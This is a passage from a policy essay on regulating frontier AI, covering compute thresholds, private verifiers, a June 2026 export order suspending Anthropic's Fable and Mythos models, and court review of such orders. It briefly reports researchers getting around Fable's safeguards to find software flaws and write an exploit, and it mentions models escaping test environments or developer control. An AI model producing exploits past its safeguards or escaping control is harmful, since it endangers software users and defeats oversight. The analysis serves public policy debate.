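The threat of losing a licence is a weaker safeguard when the harm is rare. If a careless verifier cleared five dangerous models, each with a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, it would take 200 years on average for a catastrophe to expose the mistake. Smaller incidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment, happen much more often and provide evidence about the quality of a verifier's work. A regulator overseeing verifiers therefore needs developers to report those incidents too.

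Khan questions whether a private market is necessary. With roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, she argues, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. It would still need to hire people whom those laboratories pay very well. A lower compute threshold strengthens the case for private verifiers at the second stage because it covers more developers.

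### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

After testing, someone has to decide what to do about a dangerous model. Giving officials discretion lets them correct the errors of a crude compute threshold, but it also gives powerful companies a reason to seek their favor. Khan warns that a body able to revise its own standards is permanently open to influence from the most technically capable party before it, which is usually a developer. Officials may also act arbitrarily or do nothing, and when they do nothing, there is rarely a decision that anyone can challenge.

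The US government used broad discretion in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw.

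On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, ending a 19-day suspension.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. They take effect without public consultation, and the government does not publish them. Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited two provisions:

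- section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China and Russia
- a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither fits well. The order covered people from every foreign country, not only those in section 744.22, and did not identify any military-intelligence use. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. In 2016 the same department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds. The government could reply that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities by distilling its answers.

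Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis was at least plausible, though he wrote before the letter was public. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

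The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The department had published no standard that would let an outsider judge whether the order was a reasonable response to an uncooperative company, as Sacks's account implies, or removed almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, as Anthropic's implies.

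A compute threshold could not have identified the danger in this case, because it lay in a gap in Fable's safeguards that nobody could have calculated from the model's training compute. Officials acted within three days of the release. In response, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, again by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

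But other developers learned very little about how to avoid the same treatment, since even passing a government review had not protected Fable. The reasons for imposing and lifting the order were both unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Some observers suspected a vendetta because Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate ban. The suspicion may be unfair, but without a published test the officials had no good way to disprove it.

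### An official or a judge

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would make such an order much harder to issue. Only a federal judge in the District of Columbia could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An outside evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

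The department would probably have failed this test in June, because it would have had to persuade a judge that a technique for finding software flaws threatened $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic showed that older models could do the same. Whether that supports the bill depends on who was right about the danger. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the company drafting the standard would also have to obey it.

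California's November recommendations would have a court review an order after it is issued rather than before. UA.News reports that a developer could ask for a temporary injunction, but the order would stay in force during the review.

| | Commerce order of June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | The department | A federal judge, at the department's request | State officials |
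| What they must find | No published test | Imminent risk above fixed levels of damage or casualties | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing control |
| When the order takes effect | At once | After the judge rules | At once |
| Limits on the order | None published | Only three sources of risk count | The least restrictive measure that works, ending when the danger has passed |

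The choice between a judge first and a judge afterwards depends partly on how often officials are right. Say a court needs a week to rule, and a week's suspension costs a developer and its customers $70 million. If the danger is real, the model has a 35 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage during that week, an expected loss of $350 million. Acting at once pays when the probability *p* that the danger is real satisfies

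*p* × 350 > 70, or *p* > 0.2.

On these invented figures, officials should act before the court does if they are right more than one time in five. Better evaluations strengthen the case for giving officials this power because they raise *p*, but acting on rumours or grudges lowers *p*.

All of these tests, except the one Commerce never published, require imminent danger. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but criticizes it for this. It wants the government to be able to press a company to fix a weakness early, with measures milder than a shutdown. A regulator that can only stop a model will hesitate to do so over a moderate problem, and may do nothing until the problem is severe.

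### What Loper Bright changes

American courts now give agencies less room to decide what a law covers. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still be persuaded by the agency's reasoning.

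A statute might cover any AI model "posing a serious risk to national security" without saying who interprets those words. An agency might decide that they cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that writes good malicious software. The developer could then ask a court to read the phrase more narrowly, and the court would not have to accept the agency's reading. A statute that covers models "above 10^26 operations" leaves much less to dispute, apart from questions such as whether fine-tuning counts.

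Congress can still let an agency decide which models a law covers, if it does so explicitly. It could set a threshold of 10^26 operations and authorise the Commerce Department to change the figure, or to add smaller models with specified dangerous capabilities. A court would then check that the department had stayed within its authority and given good reasons. The ruling concerns the meaning of laws rather than findings of fact, so judges still tend to respect an agency's technical finding that a particular model can help someone make a pathogen.

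An agency that changes binding rules normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision. Khan thinks this protects against capture, because everyone can see who asked for what. The process also takes months, during which a developer may release a new generation of models.

Export controls are an exception to much of this. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary law on consultation and judicial review, the same law on which *Loper Bright* rests. A company that receives a letter like the one sent to Anthropic may therefore have to argue that the department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. These exemptions let the department act quickly against a dangerous model, but they also make export control law a poor foundation for a permanent system.

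### When a weak regulator should rely on the number

A regulator with few evaluators often has to choose between releasing untested models from the duties at the deadline and keeping them covered. In the earlier table, keeping them covered puts 6 more dangerous models and 14 more harmless ones under the law. Covering each additional dangerous model therefore costs 14/6, or about 2.3, times as much as applying the duties to one harmless model.

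| Consequence of staying above the threshold | Cost for each harmless model | Cost for each additional dangerous model covered |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and basic security | $0.2 million | About $0.5 million |
| Full safety duties | $5 million | About $12 million |
| A ban that wastes a training run of 10^26 operations | $70 million | About $163 million |

The first figure is invented, the second is the one assumed throughout, and the third is Heim and Koessler's estimate for renting the chips.

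For light duties, a weak regulator does better with a fixed compute threshold. It doesn't need to understand a model to check whether the developer filed an incident report, and the developer can't escape the duty by wearing down an overworked evaluator or lobbying a friendly official. The compute figure still has to be verified, but company records and former employees can help with that even years later, though they are less help in establishing whether a model was dangerous at a particular time.

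A compute threshold is a poor substitute for judgment in decisions about bans and other heavy measures, so a weak regulator should use it as a filter. The regulator can keep testing manageable by setting the threshold high enough that it can test most of the models it flags, or by paying outside evaluators it chooses itself. Flagging 10 models and testing them all protects the public better than flagging 30, testing 10 and letting the other 20 through untested, provided the 10 largest models include most of the dangerous ones. If they don't, the regulator needs more evaluators, because changing the threshold will not find the rest.

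A legislature could accept the cost of a ban based on compute alone if it believes that preventing a catastrophe is worth far more than $163 million. It would then be choosing a fixed threshold because of its beliefs about the danger, and a better-staffed regulator might not change its mind. For other legislatures, the regulator's weakness is a reason to write the rule for missed deadlines carefully. Light duties can continue until a test is finished, but a ban should lapse unless officials produce evidence about the model. The developer should not have to wait 19 days to learn what that evidence is.
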